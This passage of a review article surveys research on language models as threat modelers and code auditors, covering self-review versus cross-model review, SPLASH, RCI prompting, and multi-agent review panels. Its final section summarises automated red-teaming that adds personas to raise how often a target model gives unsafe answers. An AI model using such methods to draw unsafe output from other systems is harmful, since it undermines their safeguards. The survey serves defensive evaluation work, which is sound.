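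Crossman and colleagues had a manual threat model for every system but couldn't use them as a reference set, because the experts' practices were not standardized enough. Of precision and coverage, the Auspex test therefore measures only precision, and the ThreMoLIA test measures only coverage. The 65% from one test and the 92% from the other don't show that models are good at both.

### Why the results seem to conflict

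| Study | What counts as the right answer | Who or what judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamov and colleagues | Flaws built into two applications | An expert | 73% to 100% coverage |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Threats from novices and experts | Sentence-matching software | Low performance, worst on expert-level threats |
| Crossman and colleagues | An expert's opinion of each threat | The expert who had modeled the system | 65% precision |

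The reference sets probably explain a large part of the conflict. VulnBank's flaws are mostly the kind described in textbooks, which are part of a model's training data. An expert reviewing a face-recognition login may think of threats that depend on how that system stores and compares faces, and much less has been written about those. A model could therefore do well on VulnBank and badly on the login.

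The models differ too. GPT-5 is considerably stronger than GPT-4-Turbo, and in the test by Munshi and colleagues, coverage on STRIDE without examples or diagram code ranged from 57% to 96% depending on the model. The strongest models have improved since these experiments, so the low scores may be out of date. Better models don't remove the effect of scoring differences, though. GPT-4.1's score fell by half when the categories became finer, which the model's age doesn't explain.

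In studies that only count covered flaws, adding threats to the list can raise a tool's score but never lower it. A tool that printed all 35 combinations of element and category for the web service, with a sentence on each, might cover nearly every flaw and leave the developer no better informed. Evaluators could limit this by scoring only the ten threats that a tool ranks highest. The tool would then have to rank threats by importance, which STRIDE does not explain how to do.

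### Threats that match nothing on the list

An evaluator can't attack a design on paper to check whether a reported threat is real, so they have to decide how to score threats that aren't in the reference set. That decision can affect the audit's score more than the quality of the audit does.

Imagine an audit of the web service that lists 30 threats. The reference set has 12, and 9 of the 30 match one each, so the coverage is 75%. A reviewer then reads the other 21 and finds that 6 are real threats which the experts overlooked, 8 are generic and 7 are false. The precision could be any of these:

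| What the evaluator accepts | Accepted threats | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Only matches | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Matches and overlooked threats | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Everything that isn't false | 23 of 30 | 77% |
| Everything that fits a STRIDE category | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Coverage changes as well. With the 6 overlooked threats added to the reference set, the audit has found 15 of 18, or 83%.

Accepting only threats that match the experts' list assumes the list is complete, which is hard to defend for any real system. Accepting every threat that fits a category is hardly better, because almost any sentence about an attack fits one. The 50% figure is the most informative for a developer who wants to know what to change, since generic threats take time to read and don't change the design. A beginner who has never heard of software updates might reasonably prefer the 77% figure.

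Some threats don't fit any of these groups because the design doesn't show whether they are real. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) give an example of a deliberately bogus threat, in which an attacker without an account submits code to a GitHub project. They classify it as bogus because project owners can set rules that protect parts of the project from such changes. By that reasoning, the threat is false only if the owner has switched the rules on, and a diagram wouldn't show this.

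At the design stage, a possible threat can be useful even if the design doesn't settle whether it is real, because the developer can turn it into a requirement, such as "switch on the protection rules before the first release". This works best if the model states the assumption behind the threat. A prompt can ask for these assumptions and for a separate list of questions that the design leaves open, which the developer can answer instead of disputing findings.

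Using a second model to sort the threats is cheaper than using an expert, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that generated them. *ThreatForest* used three model raters with different priorities, followed by a checking model that could only lower their scores and had to cite a defect to do so. According to its evaluation, such raters can still share the generator's blind spots, and human experts review the ratings and make the final decision. The rule against raising scores stops the checking model from inflating them, but also prevents it from correcting the score of a good threat that all the raters undervalued.

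### Whether a model's advice helps people judge threats

Mbaka and Tuma tested the step of judging whether a threat is real. In a pilot experiment, 41 master's students sorted 20 threats, half real and half bogus, for two common programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group could ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) about each threat, another received a data flow diagram, a third had both, and the fourth had neither.

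| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Share of accepted threats that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| ChatGPT and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

(The last column is calculated from the group averages.) Students with ChatGPT accepted more real threats and also more bogus ones. The group with both kinds of help could hardly tell them apart, accepting 81% of the real threats and 74% of the bogus ones. Students with no help had the highest share of real threats among the threats they accepted.

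Much of this may be due to how the students used the advice. All 21 students with access to ChatGPT took its first answer, and only 2 of them had hands-on security experience. A question like "Is this a realistic threat?" also makes it easy for a model to agree. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. Each group had about ten students, so the ranking of the groups could change if the study were repeated. Still, the pattern resembles the effect of the strict prompts in the grading experiments.

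It is less clear whether diagrams help. In a later experiment by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, 98 students in two countries tried to sort real threats from fabricated ones. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components, thought the data flow diagrams more useful, but they weren't significantly better at the task. People's sense that they understand a design is therefore a poor check on whether they have judged its threats correctly.

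Mbaka and Tuma designed their pilot to prepare for an experiment with working practitioners, who might question a model's first answer more often than students do. No results from that experiment seem to have been published. For now, as a precaution, a team can have someone who knows the system judge each threat before seeing a model's opinion of it.

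## Models auditing code that they or other models generated

When a developer asks the model that wrote a design to review it as a hostile reviewer, the model may overlook flaws for the same reason it introduced them. The problem is worse the more the writer and reviewer, or two reviewers, make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the flaws in a design. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 16% of the flaws (40% of 40%), but if they miss exactly the same flaws, that figure is 40% and the second review finds nothing new.

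Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that generated code is usually close to the second case, because a generator and a reviewer from the same model family share their architecture, training data and training goals. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which advocates replacing human reviewers with coding agents, accepts that a model family may fail to flag the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write.

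Giving a model a new role does not change its weights (learned parameters). The role can therefore make the review more independent only if the model's blind spots come partly from its situation, such as the conversation so far or the task of writing code rather than criticizing it.

### The same conversation, a new session or another model

The easiest way to have a model review its own code is to ask in the same conversation, where its context still includes the original request and everything it said about the code. A new session removes that history but uses the same weights. Switching to a different model changes the weights as well, though both models probably learned from much of the same public text and code.

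*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all three. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 items in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The errors were not limited to security flaws and included wrong facts and missing functions. Claude and three models from other companies then reviewed every item three times under each condition.

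| Reviewer | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

(F1 is a combined score that is high only when coverage and precision are both high. The precision figures are too low if reviewers also found real errors that nobody had planted.)

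Of these conditions, only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the new session, and it was worse. The new session did 1.5 points better than the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. The two also found largely the same errors. Two new-session reviews shared 52% of their combined findings, while a new-session review and a same-conversation review shared 60%. Changing the model reduced the overlap to 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

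In the main comparison, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two Claude reviews in new sessions. But the GPT-5.4 review alone also found 42.7%. The mixed pair found only about 4 percentage points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and that difference wasn't significant. Much of the gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer, regardless of which model wrote the code, rather than from combining reviewers that find different errors.

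The same numbers roughly indicate how independent the two models' misses were. The Claude review found 37% of the errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 43%. Together they would have found 64% if their misses were unrelated, and 43% if the Claude review had caught nothing that the GPT-5.4 review missed. They actually found 57%, about two thirds of the way from 43% to 64%.

On the code items, Claude in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 with the same prompt had 29.8%. On the tutorials, Claude had 24.5% and GPT-5.4 had 40.7%. If writing the code had made Claude more likely to miss flaws in it, one would expect Claude to do badly on the code items. However, Song didn't test these differences for significance. A program also matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, and nobody can check the records of the Claude reviews against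 the model's raw output.

### Recognizing a flaw and avoiding it

The main reply to the independence argument is that a model can recognize flaws that it fails to avoid. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give the example of a model that has to write code to store passwords in scrambled form. The code may work and pass its tests but omit the salt, the random data that makes identical passwords look different once scrambled. A capable model that made this mistake can still point it out when asked for a review, so it had the knowledge but didn't use it when writing the code.

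*Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs they had generated, all with flaws that a mathematical solver had proved. When asked to review their own programs for vulnerabilities, the models flagged 70 (79%).

That is good evidence against the claim that the same weights always have the same blind spots. It is weaker evidence that self-review works, because all 89 programs were vulnerable and the test couldn't reveal false alarms. False alarms are a real risk, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed review prompts can make models report errors in correct code. A better test would require the model to tell its secure programs from its insecure ones.

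### How SPLASH chooses among candidate programs

SPLASH, published in October 2026, audits model-generated code by comparing several programs that one model wrote for the same task. An auditor, which may be the model that wrote the programs or a different one, reads each program under two instructions. One is "Review this implementation for security vulnerabilities, as an attacker would", and the other is to review readability and style. Under both, the auditor is supposed to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing.

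The auditor never writes its answer. SPLASH instead goes through the existing program token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and calculates how likely the auditor would be to copy each token under each instruction. The difference is the audit pressure on that token:

pressure = log(probability of copying in the style review) − log(probability of copying in the security review).

One of the generated programs is a calculator that passes the user's text to `eval`, a Python function that runs whatever it receives. Right after `eval`, the style reviewer has a 51% probability of copying the program's next token, and the security reviewer has less than 1%. The pressure there is at least log(0.51 ÷ 0.01), or about 3.9. If both reviewers gave the token the same low probability, the pressure would be zero, so subtracting the style review removes complaints unrelated to security.

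From these values SPLASH makes its choice:

1. It removes all comments before scoring, so that a remark such as "prevents path traversal" can't influence the auditor.
2. It sets negative pressures to zero and adds up the rest for each statement in the program.
3. It gives the program the score of its worst statement.
4. It picks the candidate with the lowest score.

Summing over the whole program would penalize long programs, which are often the secure ones because they contain more checks. If a check is missing, the effect appears at the line after the gap, where the auditor would have inserted the check.

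The scores can also be interpreted as probabilities, assuming that a security reviewer makes every edit a style reviewer would make and adds some for security. Once the reviewer has copied everything before a given statement, the chance that a security fix starts at that statement is then 1 − e^(−pressure), or 98% for a pressure of 3.9. These probabilities are idealized because the assumption fails wherever the pressure is negative.

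### Self-audit against a fixed auditor

Rahman and colleagues used 899 programming tasks with security tests that run the code, so their results don't depend on a judge's opinion. Eleven open models wrote six programs per task. The main comparison covers the 1,305 cases in which a model had written at least one secure and one insecure working program. Picking at random gave a secure program 54% of the time. Picking the program whose author had been least uncertain while writing it gave 65%, self-audit 68%, and a fixed auditor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 74%. (The paper's breakdown by model has lower averages for uncertainty and self-audit, 60% and 64%.)

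These figures assume that the developer has already used tests to discard programs that don't work. Without those tests, 87% of the fixed auditor's working picks were secure, compared with 81% for self-audit, 79% for uncertainty and 74% for random choice.

Self-audit beat the author's own uncertainty for 8 of the 11 models. It failed for some of the smaller ones. Six of the models show the range:

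| Author of the code | Random | Own uncertainty | Self-audit | Fixed auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56% | 66% | 50% | 84% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 50% | 67% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 53% | 62% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 57% | 60% | 68% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54% | 54% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56% | 64% | 72% | 72% |

The smallest model did worse than chance when auditing its own code, while the fixed auditor did very well on the same code. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B (33 billion parameters), which is about as large as the fixed auditor, the fixed auditor was only 3 points better than self-audit. Its advantage therefore looks more like a difference in ability than a benefit of independence.

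The last row is a more direct test because the fixed auditor was judging its own code. It beat random choice by 16 points, compared with 19 and 23 points on code from the other two models of similar size in the table and 15 points on code from GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model. The auditor did roughly as well on its own code as on comparable code by others. With only 87 cases in that row, the test could miss a moderate disadvantage, but it would probably have shown if the auditor were much worse at finding its own flaws.

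To check whether the fixed auditor prefers its own code, Rahman and colleagues also left out the programs it had written. The result stayed the same. This is weak evidence about self-preference, however, because all the candidates for one choice have the same author. An auditor that rated its own work too highly would overrate all of them, and its pick wouldn't change.

The same fixed auditor also answered yes or no to "Does this implementation contain a security vulnerability?", a prompt that doesn't mention an attacker. Choosing programs by the probability of "yes" gave a secure one 74.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for audit pressure, so the attacker's viewpoint was evidently not needed for choosing a secure program. Audit pressure is more useful for locating a flaw, since it ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs.

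Even a perfect auditor could not solve the problem by choosing among programs alone, because 86% of the insecure working programs had no secure alternative among the same model's attempts at the same setting, so somebody would have to change the code.

### Criticizing and rewriting

Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), a prompting technique from 2023, has the model make the changes. For security it works like this:

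1. The model writes the code.
2. A second prompt contains the code and asks the model to review it and find security problems.
3. A third prompt contains the code and the review, and asks for an improved version.
4. The second and third steps can start again with the new version.

None of these prompts needs a persona. Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, compared RCI with a persona on 150 tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code. The persona prompt said to act as a software security expert and then asked for secure Python code. A conventional scanner counted the weaknesses, on average per program:

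| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Request for "secure" code | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Expert persona and "secure" | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| RCI | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

GPT-4's programs had a total of 109 weaknesses with the plain request, 98 with the persona and 38 with RCI. The second and third rows differ only in the role, and the role did not help any of the three models. All the models are very old, and each wrote only one program per task and prompt. But this is one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of a security role, though the role was for writing code, not auditing it.

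Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, repeated the comparison with ten programs for each of 202 tasks. They sent the code for review in a separate request, without the original conversation, so the review resembles one in a new session. The table shows the change in the share of programs that two scanners both flagged as vulnerable.

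| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Act as a software security expert" | +0.4% | −35.3% | not tested |
| "Security-aware" developer who "avoids weaknesses" | +7.9% | −47.0% | −56.0% |
| One round of RCI | −24.5% | −49.5% | −64.7% |

RCI was again the best of these, but for the newer models, a single sentence in the first prompt produced most of the same improvement. Telling models that security matters may therefore be largely enough to make them apply their security training, without a separate review. The most effective sentence assigned a role but also included an instruction, so the role itself may have contributed nothing.

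RCI can also break working code. On a set of ordinary programming problems, the share that GPT-4o mini solved at the first attempt fell from 87% to 77% after one round of RCI. This could account for some of the apparent security gain, because code that no longer works may also have lost the part with the flaw.

The scanners are another reason for caution, because in the SPLASH experiments conventional scanners found a relevant problem in 15% of the insecure working programs and in 12% of the secure ones. Tony and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that their scanner agreed well with human reviewers, but a rewrite can still remove the patterns scanners look for and leave subtler flaws in place.

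### When revision makes code worse

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, seem to contradict the RCI results. They started with ten C and Java programs that had passed scanners and expert review, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row, without human help, using each of four kinds of prompt. They found 387 new vulnerabilities. Requests for new features led to 158 of them, requests for speed to 124, and vague requests to make the code better to 67. Requests to review and improve security led to the fewest, 38, but the original programs had none. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five rounds.

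With the security prompts, GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with ones it wrote itself, or added layers of encryption and validation that didn't fit together. A model that is told a program has problems is likely to change something.

The two results are compatible because the RCI experiments started with tasks chosen to produce flaws, while this experiment started with clean code. To use invented numbers, each revision might remove half of the existing flaws and add one new flaw to every second program.

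| Average number of flaws | Start | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very flawed programs | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Flawless programs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The same reviser improves the first group and harms the second, bringing both toward an average of one flaw. This matters more as models improve. In the SPLASH tests, a small set of 80 tasks, only 6% of the working programs by Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure, so an automatic rewrite would mostly change secure code.

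*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports something similar for programming problems with hidden tests. Self-review had opposite outcomes for Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. The suggested explanation is that Claude had already checked its draft thoroughly while writing it, so there was little left for a second pass to find. Reviewers sometimes broke working drafts, for example by tidying up a delicate boundary case. A developer can avoid this risk by asking only for findings and deciding which to act on.

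Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, found no significant benefit from security-aware prompts. They gave five models from 2024 the same 200 tasks in four languages. The most elaborate prompt listed likely weaknesses and told the model to write the code, review it line by line and output a corrected version, all in one reply. Across all models and languages, programs from this prompt had 258 vulnerabilities, compared with 202 in programs from the plain request. The elaborate prompt also produced about 19% more code, which accounts for much of the difference.

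The model never received its finished code back with a separate request to criticize it, so the study didn't test RCI. For each combination of model and language, at most 10% of the programs had a vulnerability, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It does suggest that adding "now review your code" to a long prompt is a poor substitute for a separate review step.

### Blind spots that different models share

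Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independent errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have matched 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

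Zietsman shows what shared blind spots can look like in a code review. In a first small experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs in code that Claude had written, every time. A later one used five functions that broke a rule from a specialized field, without stating the rule. Four tools reviewed each function five times:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
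|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On fuel reserves, Claude confidently defended the wrong values in all five runs. Only Gemini caught the mistake, so using a second company's model helped here only if that model was Gemini. No model caught the error in the diagnosis codes. The two Claude-based tools differed on the ship numbers, so models from one family don't always miss the same errors. The experiment is very small, and the functions were designed to be hard for a reviewer who doesn't know the rule.

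Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, found a similar weakness in industrial use. Four model judges already in production found only about 45% to 63% of the errors in generated COBOL programs, and consistently lacked some specialist knowledge. In response, the researchers built a conventional program to check for more than 30 issues that experts had identified.

Models also tend to favor their own output when they grade it, as Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concerns a related bias, from labels that name the author. Such labels are easy to leave out of a review prompt. It is unclear how much self-preference matters for security audits, since a model that grades its own essay generously may still report a missing permission check in its own code.

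Missing knowledge seems a bigger problem than favoritism, and a developer can often supply it. Zietsman noticed this by accident, when the descriptions in one set of functions turned out to state the rules that the code broke. Claude could compare the code with the descriptions, so the experiment had to start again without them. In the web service, the company might have a rule that support staff may see the names of customers' files but not open them. If nobody has written the rule down, any model would treat a page that lets support staff open files as a useful feature. If the prompt includes the rule, even the model that wrote the page can check the page against it.

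## Several reviewer roles instead of one

A developer with only one model can give it several roles, run each role in its own session and combine the findings, hoping that together they cover more than any single reviewer would. People do something similar when they ask a database specialist and a network specialist to review the same design.

The roles can differ in personality or in assigned task. For the small web service, a cautious reviewer and an aggressive one might both look at the whole design. If the tasks differ instead, one reviewer might check only the file uploads, another might check only whether each page verifies that the user is allowed to see the record, and a third might argue that the reported flaws are harmless.

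Giving reviewers different personalities is likely to add less than giving them different tasks, because a personality may only change how many possible flaws the model reports. Suppose the model finds ten possible flaws in the web service and rates some as more likely than others. If the cautious reviewer reports the top three and the aggressive one reports all ten, combining their lists adds nothing to the longer one. Real lists would differ somewhat more, but so would two lists from the same prompt. A different task can change which parts of the design the model examines, so it can reveal possible flaws that the model would otherwise have missed.

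### Cautious and aggressive reviewers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, tested personalities in a system that handles exam questions roughly as a journal handles manuscripts:

1. An author model writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. Several reviewer models judge the answer right or wrong and give reasons, without seeing each other's reviews.
3. A meta-reviewer reads the reviews and accepts or rejects the answer.
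4. After a rejection, the author model revises the answer or stands by it.

The standard reviewer prompt is neutral and warns against finding faults that don't exist. In the variant with personalities, a conservative reviewer was to call an answer wrong only for a decisive error confirmed by two separate checks. An aggressive reviewer was to call it wrong if any essential step was missing or unjustified. These are the average accuracies over five models:

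| Test | Neutral reviewers | Reviewers with personalities |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1% | 84.4% |

Scores fell with personalities in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and test, rose in 3 and stayed the same in 1. Each score comes from only 100 questions, run three times, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. But all five models scored lower on both GPQA and GSM8K, which is less likely to be chance.

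Wang and colleagues suggest that the personalities added little because the models' ordinary randomness already made the reviews diverse. They also found that aggressive reviewers often criticized correct answers needlessly, which could confuse the meta-reviewer and lead the author model to change an answer that was right. The prompt made such criticism likely, since it told the aggressive reviewer to list at least two faults even in a correct answer. A milder prompt might have done less damage, but "Tell me what is wrong with this design" also presupposes that something is wrong. In an audit, the needless criticism would appear in the report as false positives.

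*Agents with Feelings?* (2026) reports more favourable results for personalities. It tested teams of software agents with different mixtures of personality and emotion, and with the smallest of four models, 22 of 24 mixtures beat the baseline on code review. However, the gap between the best and worst mixture was only 0.4 to 1.1 BLEU points, depending on the model. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a review shares with a reference text, so a higher score doesn't show that the review found more real flaws.

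### One check for each kind of flaw

*iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides a security review among 38 "prompt experts", which are procedures rather than characters. Experienced developers wrote each one to detect a single kind of flaw. A conventional program first scans the code and activates only the relevant experts, so code that never allocates memory isn't checked for memory leaks.

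For example, the model acting as the expert for integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) answers two smaller questions instead of deciding directly whether there is an overflow. Does the program use the result somewhere dangerous, such as to set the size of a block of memory, and does it check the numbers first? Ordinary code then reports a flaw if the program uses the result dangerously without checking the numbers.

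The main measure in the study is F1, the combined score of precision and coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage).

An audit with 90% precision and 10% coverage has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%. The test set had 345 flawed programs and 337 sound ones from a company's past code reviews. All rows below are results for Qwen-2.5.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
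|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.5% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| Single questions instead of the experts | 75.3% | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| One request for all security flaws | 73.6% | 41.3% | 45.6% |
| One request with a list of flaw types | 62.5% | 30.8% | 39.0% |

The figures are averages weighted by type of flaw, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. In the second row, Peng and colleagues replaced the experts with single questions about whether a security issue exists. F1 fell from 63.98% to 47.17%, almost entirely because the system missed more flaws. They kept the activation step, so the experts' detailed instructions must account for the difference.

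In the last row, giving the model the whole list of flaw types at once produced worse results than giving it no list, which is a reason not to put all the tasks into one prompt. Naming a type of vulnerability did help in the WordPress experiment, but each prompt there named only the one type that was present.

The system had advantages that a developer with a new design would lack. The company's developers wrote the checks for the kinds of flaw the company cared about, and the test set also came from the company. Even so, engineers judged 40% of the system's comments misleading.

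A panel can also divide a program by area. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) looks for broken access control, which lets a user of a web service open someone else's record. The system first maps a program's routes, the addresses at which it accepts requests. For each route, an agent works out what the code should guarantee, such as "only the owner can read this invoice", and tries to construct a request that violates it. The system found 19 of 30 known flaws in 25 open-source projects, while an agent using the same model without this structure found 3. A model acting as judge confirmed 51% of the system's findings.

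When Duarte and colleagues separated the components, going route by route accounted for the gain in coverage. Trying to construct a violation cut the number of reports by a third without losing any known flaws. The programs had a median of 220 routes, so the structured audit probably read far more than the single agent did. But one purpose of dividing the tasks is to get more read. A single agent chooses what to read and leaves no record of what it skipped.

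These studies don't separate the effect of a job title from that of a procedure, but an experiment on data-science tasks does. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave GPT-4o mini either no role or one of four job titles. On one dataset, F1 was 65.3% without a title and between 65.0% and 65.8% with one. When the model also received a procedure written by experts, F1 was 94.6% without a title and between 94.5% and 95.0% with one. The small effect of job titles agrees with the small effects of single personas on exam questions. The procedure raised F1 so much that it must have supplied much of the solution, and such a procedure is harder to write for flaws nobody has found yet.

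### A trial for each function

Reviewers can also have opposing tasks. In *VulTrial*, which Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, modeled on a court, four roles examine one function at a time:

| Role | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher (prosecutor) | The code | Possible vulnerabilities, with reasons and likely impact |
| Code author (defence) | The code and the accusations | A refutation or a proposed fix for each |
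| Moderator (judge) | The code and both sides | A neutral summary |
| Review board (jury) | The code and everything above | A verdict, severity and recommended action for each |

The system flags a function only if the board calls at least one vulnerability valid, rates it as high severity and recommends fixing it immediately. A user can loosen this rule to catch more flaws, but this also produces more false alarms.

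The test set had 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, one flawed and one sound, with at least 80% of their text in common. To get a pair right, a method had to flag the flawed function and clear the sound one. The comparison included a single reviewer that reasoned step by step and GPTLens, an earlier system with auditors and a harsh critic. All three used GPT-4o:

| Method | Pairs right | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged |
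|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 9.2% | 19% | 17% |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 66% | 62% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 60% | 53% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published pair results. The mock trial doubled the number of pairs judged correctly, the result Widyasari and colleagues emphasize. It had fewer false alarms than GPTLens but three times as many as the single reviewer. Its precision was about 53%, practically the same as the single reviewer's, compared with 50% for flagging every function.

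Most of VulTrial's gain came from giving the two functions in a pair different verdicts more often. The single reviewer gave different verdicts for 69 pairs and got them the right way round in 40 (58%). VulTrial did so for 131 pairs and was right in 81 (62%). At these rates, in the earlier system with 20 flawed and 180 sound components, VulTrial would produce about 12 real findings and 95 false ones, and the single reviewer about 4 real and 30 false.

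Removing roles shows what each contributes. For this test, the researchers used a version whose moderator had extra training on 50 pairs.

| Roles present | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 47% |
| No code author | 78% | 74% |
| No moderator | 16% | 15% |
| No moderator or code author | 76% | 71% |
| No moderator or review board | 96% | 97% |

Adding the defence cut false alarms from 74% to 47%, but it also led the panel to clear many real flaws. The gap between the two columns grew from 5 to 10 percentage points, so the defence made the panel slightly better at telling flawed code from sound code. The moderator only writes a summary, yet without the moderator the board cleared almost everything. The roles therefore had a much larger effect on how readily the panel flagged functions as flawed than on how well it told flawed functions from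 sound ones.

Running three rounds of debate instead of one didn't help. The share of sound functions flagged rose from 47% to 56% as the code author conceded more of the accusations. The study used GPT-4o, which is very old, and a current model might argue both sides much better. The study also has no control in which four neutral reviewers each examine the code, so some of the gain could come from the extra calls to the model.

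A role that checks findings did better in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026). Three expert agents found every flawed sample but also flagged 119 of 130 sound ones. Adding a verifier reduced the false alarms to 78 without losing a real flaw. Without the verifier, the three experts had an F1 of 68.9%, lower than the 71.4% of a single expert. However, the verifier was a different company's model, and different models tend to detect different problems, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of model rather than the role.

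Reviewers can agree on a false finding even when told to refute it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in which agents had to try to disprove each finding. More than 80 agents endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in a cryptographic program, and a single test disproved it. The paper is a case report from one operator and has no comparison to show which parts of the method worked.

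### Personas in automated red-teaming

Red-teaming an AI model is a different search problem, where trying a wide range of approaches is valuable in itself. Testers look for requests that make the model give an unsafe answer. Automated systems rewrite a set of starting requests many times and record which versions succeed. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to one such system, RainbowPlus, which already varied the type of risk and the style of attack.

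The experiment used two fixed expert personas, including a political strategist, and two fixed ordinary-user personas, including a yoga instructor. In other conditions, a model generated a new persona to suit each request. Each condition produced 2,000 requests, with GPT-4o as the attacker, the target and the judge.

| Personas added | Successful requests | Rounds with at least one success | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
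|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Fixed experts | 18% and 28% | 60% and 78% | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Fixed ordinary users | 13% and 13% | 45% and 40% | 0.60 and 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |

All the personas raised the success rate, but the fixed experts narrowed the search because the requests kept repeating the same persona's themes. The most successful of these mostly steered the system toward a style of attack that RainbowPlus already used. Generated personas did not narrow the search in this way. Generated experts doubled the share of successful requests but hardly changed the share of rounds with any success, so many of the extra successes came in rounds where the system might have succeeded anyway.

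These personas also partly set the task, since a political strategist brings a subject and methods as well as a character. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and don't reproduce what people with those backgrounds would try. The success rate depends on an imperfect judge, and it counts successful requests rather than distinct weaknesses in the target.

### Two hundred reviewers for research papers

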